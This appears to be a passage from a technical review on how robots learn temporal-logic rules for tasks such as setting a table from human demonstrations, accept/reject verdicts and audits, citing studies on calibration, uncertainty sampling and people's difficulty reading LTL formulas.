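Both guarantees require the new task to come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and both assume that the person chooses correctly when the right answer is among the options. The user also has to interpret instructions the same way as whoever supplied the calibration answers. Sundarsingh and colleagues give an instruction with two reasonable readings that correspond to different formulas. They chose one reading as correct, and they warn that performance may suffer if the user interprets such instructions differently.

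The guarantee can still hold when the correct answer is missing from the options, provided that such cases also occur during calibration. When neither model offers the correct piece of a formula, Sundarsingh and colleagues add it by hand and give it a frequency of zero. With 200 calibration tasks and a target of 95%, ten such cases would lower the threshold to zero, so the system could no longer use scores to rule out any answer. At a target of 99%, two would be enough. If there are fewer cases than that, they count toward the failures that the target allows.

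That allowance matters because the guarantee is an average over tasks. Suppose 5% of households have a rule that the robot can't represent. A robot could fail in every one of them without ever asking a person and still meet a 95% target, so the guarantee wouldn't protect the people who live there.

A designer could still use calibration to replace the guessed numbers in the catch-all. The robot would propose plans in many households and record its estimated probability that each plan would be accepted and whether the person accepted it. If people accepted only 85% of the plans that the robot scored at about 0.94, the robot should treat a score of 0.94 as 0.85 in similar households. It should then ask the person, because 0.85 is below the threshold of 0.93.

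## What can the person's answer repair?

When a robot asks a person to judge one run, the answer can shift probability towards the person's rule only if that rule is among the formulas the robot considers. Otherwise, the answer shifts probability from one wrong formula to another, and the robot can't represent what the person meant until someone adds a formula or a proposition.

### Choosing among the listed formulas

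Shah and colleagues designed their interactive training method for the case where the rule is on the list. The person gives two demonstrations, and then the robot chooses its own test runs:

1. It compiles its belief into the machine described earlier, with minimum-regret rewards.
2. It picks the end state whose reward is closest to 0, which is where the probability of acceptance is closest to 0.5. This is called uncertainty sampling.
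3. It replaces the rewards with 1 for reaching that state, 0 for states on the way there and −1 for all others, and performs the run that this produces.
4. The person accepts or rejects the whole run, and the robot updates its belief.

In the example with φ₁ (plate before bowl, probability 0.3) and φ₂ (no order, probability 0.7), the end states have rewards of 1.0, 0.4 and −1.0, so the robot puts the bowl down first. With the four-to-one allowance for slips used earlier, acceptance raises the probability of φ₂ to about 0.99, and rejection raises that of φ₁ to about 0.89.

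In simulation, an agent had up to five places to visit and five to avoid. Shah and colleagues compared uncertainty sampling with two alternatives that used the same number of runs. In one, the agent asked about runs made of random actions, and in the other, the teacher gave more demonstrations instead of answering questions. They ran 200 trials for each number of questions from one to six, and the true formula was always among those the agent considered.

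Uncertainty sampling gave the robot beliefs that shared more clauses with the true formula, and this advantage grew with the number of questions. Demonstrations alone made the robot about as confident, but in formulas further from the true one. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations led the robot to assign high probability to formulas with too many constraints.

They then tested the method with people and a robot arm. Eighteen people took part in person and 12 by video, but three of the in-person sessions were lost to hardware failures, which left 27 people to analyse. Each person gave two demonstrations, judged three of the robot's runs, and watched three test runs. In Task 1, all five objects had to go on the table, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. Task 2 required the dinner plate and then the bowl, made the knife and fork optional,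 and prohibited the small plate.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 6 |
| True formula ranked first | 14 | 2 |
| Top formula wrong by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| Median similarity of belief to true formula | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Participants who saw an incorrect test run | 0 | 0 |

It is encouraging that no errors occurred, but with only 27 participants, the true failure rate could still be about one person in ten. Everyone used uncertainty sampling, so the study can't show how much the questions contributed. The researchers also chose both tasks, and the three-part template can express both.

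The robot has watched 20 demonstrations from a person whose only rule, that the bowl doesn't go first, is not among the formulas it considers. It gives bowl-first orders a 0.94 chance of acceptance, which is closer to 0.5 than that of any other order, so it asks about one of them. The person rejects it. The robot then assigns a probability of one third each to "no ordering constraint", "plate before bowl" and "fork before bowl".

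That answer repairs the robot's behaviour. A bowl-first run now has a negative reward, so the robot puts the bowl last even when the bowl is at the front of the cupboard. But its belief is still wrong, and more questions don't help. If the robot next asks about the other bowl-first order, its third question is about an order the person has already demonstrated five times, such as plate, bowl, fork. When the person accepts it, the robot becomes 96% sure that the plate must come before the bowl, although five other demonstrations break that rule.

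### Runs that the robot never asks about

A robot using uncertainty sampling asks last about runs that all candidate formulas accept or all reject. Shah and colleagues call such runs uninformative in their three-object example, and this is true as long as one of the candidates is correct.

One such run is the late-bowl run from the earlier example, which gets the full reward of 1.0 even though the person wants the bowl to follow the plate at the next step. The bowl-first run always has a reward closer to 0, so the robot asks about it every time. After three rejections, the robot assigns φ₁ a probability above 99.9% and still hasn't asked about the late-bowl run.

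The same thing happens with the person who wants a mug or a glass but not both, if it counts as a violation for an item to be missing when the robot stops. The robot asks about putting out neither, then the mug alone, then the glass alone. Its probability that the person will accept both stays at 1.00 throughout.

A designer can reserve some questions for audits, which are runs that all the probable candidates accept. If the person rejects one and hasn't made a mistake, none of those candidates is right. The best run to audit first is the one the robot plans to perform, because an error there will affect every dinner. It also costs little, since the person will see the table anyway. Other audits can target particular gaps in the grammar or the propositions:

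| What the robot may be unable to represent | A run to show the person |
|---|---|
| rules about the next step | the usual order, with a pause between plate and bowl |
| upper limits | the mug and the glass together |
| "whenever" rules | wiping the table, then a spill, with no second wipe |
| a missing proposition | a demonstrated order, with the gripper on the rim of the glass |

If the person accepts an audit, the robot should not count it as another demonstration, for the same reason that it should not count its other accepted runs as demonstrations.

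Candidates can also share a prohibition that the person doesn't have. Both φ₁ and φ₂ forbid the fork, so a robot that plans with them will never find out that the person would have liked one. Testing the prohibition means doing something every candidate forbids, so a description or a simulation is safer than a real run. But the simulation has to be accurate. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, describes methods in which people judge whether a generated run has the same outcome the real one would have had.

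### Adding formulas

A larger class of formulas can supply audits automatically. Roy and Huang arrange formulas in classes of increasing size. When their learner can no longer find a formula in the current class that disagrees with its hypothesis, it moves to the next class, even without evidence that the current one has failed. It then keeps the formulas in the new class that agree with every earlier label and compares them with the hypothesis.

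In the bowl example, a learner whose small class has only pairwise orderings is left with "no ordering constraint" after accepting all four demonstrated orders. A larger class adds "plate or fork before bowl", which also fits the demonstrations. The two formulas differ only on runs that start with the bowl, so the learner asks about one of those runs. The person rejects it, which leaves the correct formula.

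Roy and Huang prove that their learner finds the target if the searched class contains it and the learner compares all the rivals. With a simulated teacher, it identified all 36 targets. Beyond the ten initial traces, it used an average of 6.2 questions when any trace was possible and 2.5 in simulated environments. By default, however, only the size limit rises, while the limit on how deeply temporal operators can nest stays fixed. If "open the fridge at most three times", in the form given earlier, exceeds that nesting limit, raising the size limit would never add it.

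People can also say what is wrong with a run, which tells the learner more than a verdict. Roy and Huang give the example of a delivery robot whose user wants every pickup followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between:

G(Pickup → X(¬Pickup U Deliver)).

The user rejects a run and explains that the object should be delivered after a pickup. The learner turns this into G(Pickup → F Deliver), which is weaker than the full rule, and starts with formulas consistent with it. It finds the full rule after 16 labelled traces, instead of 20 without the explanation.

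Their experiments suggest using such explanations to decide which formulas to compare first, without excluding the others. Wrong hints often kept the learner from finding the target when they restricted the search, but never when they only set the order of comparison.

A language model could translate the person's explanation into a formula that no existing class contains. Systems that draft formulas from ordinary English usually rely on a person to check the draft. If the person says "don't start with the bowl" and the model drafts "plate before bowl", the robot needs to ask about the order fork, bowl, plate to find the error, because the person's rule allows that order and the draft forbids it.

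### Adding a proposition

The rule about the rim of the glass needs a new proposition, RimTouched, not a larger class of formulas. A designer could build a detector for it from examples of good and bad grips. The old traces don't contain RimTouched, so the robot then has to work out from its recordings when it was true.

Some recordings may not show the grip. If the software fills in RimTouched as "false" for 20 such old demonstrations, they will all seem to comply with G ¬RimTouched. Under clause counting, each one doubles the formula's weight, so together they multiply it by about a million, even though none of them shows whether the rim was touched. The robot should instead leave those demonstrations out when it scores the new clause, or average over both possibilities.

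In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu and colleagues raise two objections to relying on larger hypothesis spaces for reward functions. Even a complex space may lack what the person wants, and a robot that recomputes its space as data arrive may overfit to the latest observations. Both objections also apply to formulas and propositions.

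### Re-scoring the old evidence

A new formula needs a prior probability, which the robot can take from its catch-all hypothesis if it has one. The robot should keep some probability on the catch-all, since the enlarged list may also be wrong. It then has to score the new formula on all the old demonstrations and verdicts, using the same likelihood as for the other formulas. Giving the new formula a high probability because the person has just objected would discard everything the robot had seen before.

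Suppose that after the 20 demonstrations and the rejected bowl-first run, the designer adds "plate or fork before bowl" with a prior that is a thousandth of each existing candidate's. All 20 demonstrations satisfy its single clause, so its weight is 2²⁰/1,000, or about 1,050, compared with a total of about 1.06 for the old candidates. Its probability is therefore about 0.999, even without counting the rejection that prompted the designer to add it.

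But the old evidence supports a worse formula just as strongly. Suppose the rejected run was bowl, plate, fork. A formula that forbids only this order is

(¬Bowl U (Plate ∨ Fork)) ∨ (¬Plate U Fork).

This formula also accepts all 20 demonstrations and rejects the run the person rejected. If the designer counts it as one clause, it gets the same weight as the person's rule. A robot that adopted it would fit every answer so far and still put down the bowl first, then the fork.

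The robot can choose between the two formulas in several ways. The person's rule is shorter, so a search that starts with short formulas reaches it sooner. A likelihood that gives each acceptable order an equal probability also favours it, because it allows four orders instead of five. Over 20 demonstrations, the odds are (5/4)²⁰, or about 87 to 1. The most direct check is to ask about the order bowl, fork, plate, which only the narrower exception accepts. In general, when someone adds a formula to explain an answer, the robot should test it on at least one run that was not used to choose it.

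### Can people check a formula by reading it?

A robot could avoid many questions by showing the person its formula and asking whether it is right, because one approval would cover every possible run, while a verdict on a run covers only that run. Some learning methods rely on this kind of check. Roy and Huang describe an earlier learner by Camacho and McIlraith whose teacher must say whether a proposed formula is equivalent to the target and give a counterexample if it isn't.

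People are often bad at judging what a formula allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults on a simplified game of capture the flag. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as position. Participants saw a starting position and a formula, and had to decide whether the formula was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win, whether it allowed a losing plan, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 of 60 cases.

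Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Translating the symbols into English or showing the formula as a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right.

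When the person's rule is missing from the robot's formulas, the direction of people's errors matters more than their average accuracy. Participants tended to approve formulas, and were wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop once they find it. Someone checking "no ordering constraint" could likewise picture the plate going down first, see nothing wrong, and approve a formula that also allows the bowl to go first.

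Training doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students in a logic course and researchers who had used LTL. When translating formulas into English, a class of 57 students got 23% of answers wrong and 29 researchers got 15% wrong. For translations from English into LTL, the figures were 47% and 28%. Half of the students in that class missed that "p until q" requires q to happen eventually. The three-part template uses "until" for every ordering clause.

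A later study separates the skills further. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, asked people to decide whether a given trace satisfies a formula, to describe a formula in English, and to write a formula for an English sentence. The shares of wrong answers were:

| Respondents | Matching a trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
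|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on an AI course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 responses from the same course, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparisons between rows are unreliable. But within every row, people did best when they could see a particular trace. Siu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they reanalysed the 2022 data, although those participants had more training in logic and chose between two answers instead of three.

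### Can people judge a run by watching it?

Matching a trace to a formula still requires reading the formula. A person teaching a robot only has to compare a run with what they want. This should be easier, but none of these three studies measured it. *No Free Checker* describes human verdicts as the labels closest to the intended task, but costly to obtain.

People sometimes misjudge whether a robot has succeeded. In *Describe-Then-Act* (2026), annotators assessed 60 episodes from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and their majority verdict agreed with the recorded outcome 69.5% of the time. This casts doubt on Shah and colleagues' assumption that the person's verdicts are perfect. However, the annotators were judging success at tasks that someone else had defined, so the figure doesn't measure how often people misjudge their own dinner table.

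The person's mistakes matter most in audits, where the robot might conclude from one rejection that its whole list is wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the person has an unlisted rule that the audited run breaks, and that they give the wrong verdict 5% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others. One rejection raises the probability of a missing rule to 50%, and a second rejection of the same run raises it to 95%. If the person gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, two rejections raise it only to 22%.

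Asking again doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake each time, for example because they can't see the gripper from where they are sitting. A close-up of the gripper would help more than a second run.

Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs alongside a formula, and asking people to choose between several formulas instead of approving one. A robot can do both without showing the person any logic. For the bowl rule and its narrow exception, it could demonstrate the order bowl, fork, plate and ask, "Is this all right?" The software records which formula the answer supports, so the person only has to look at the table and answer.
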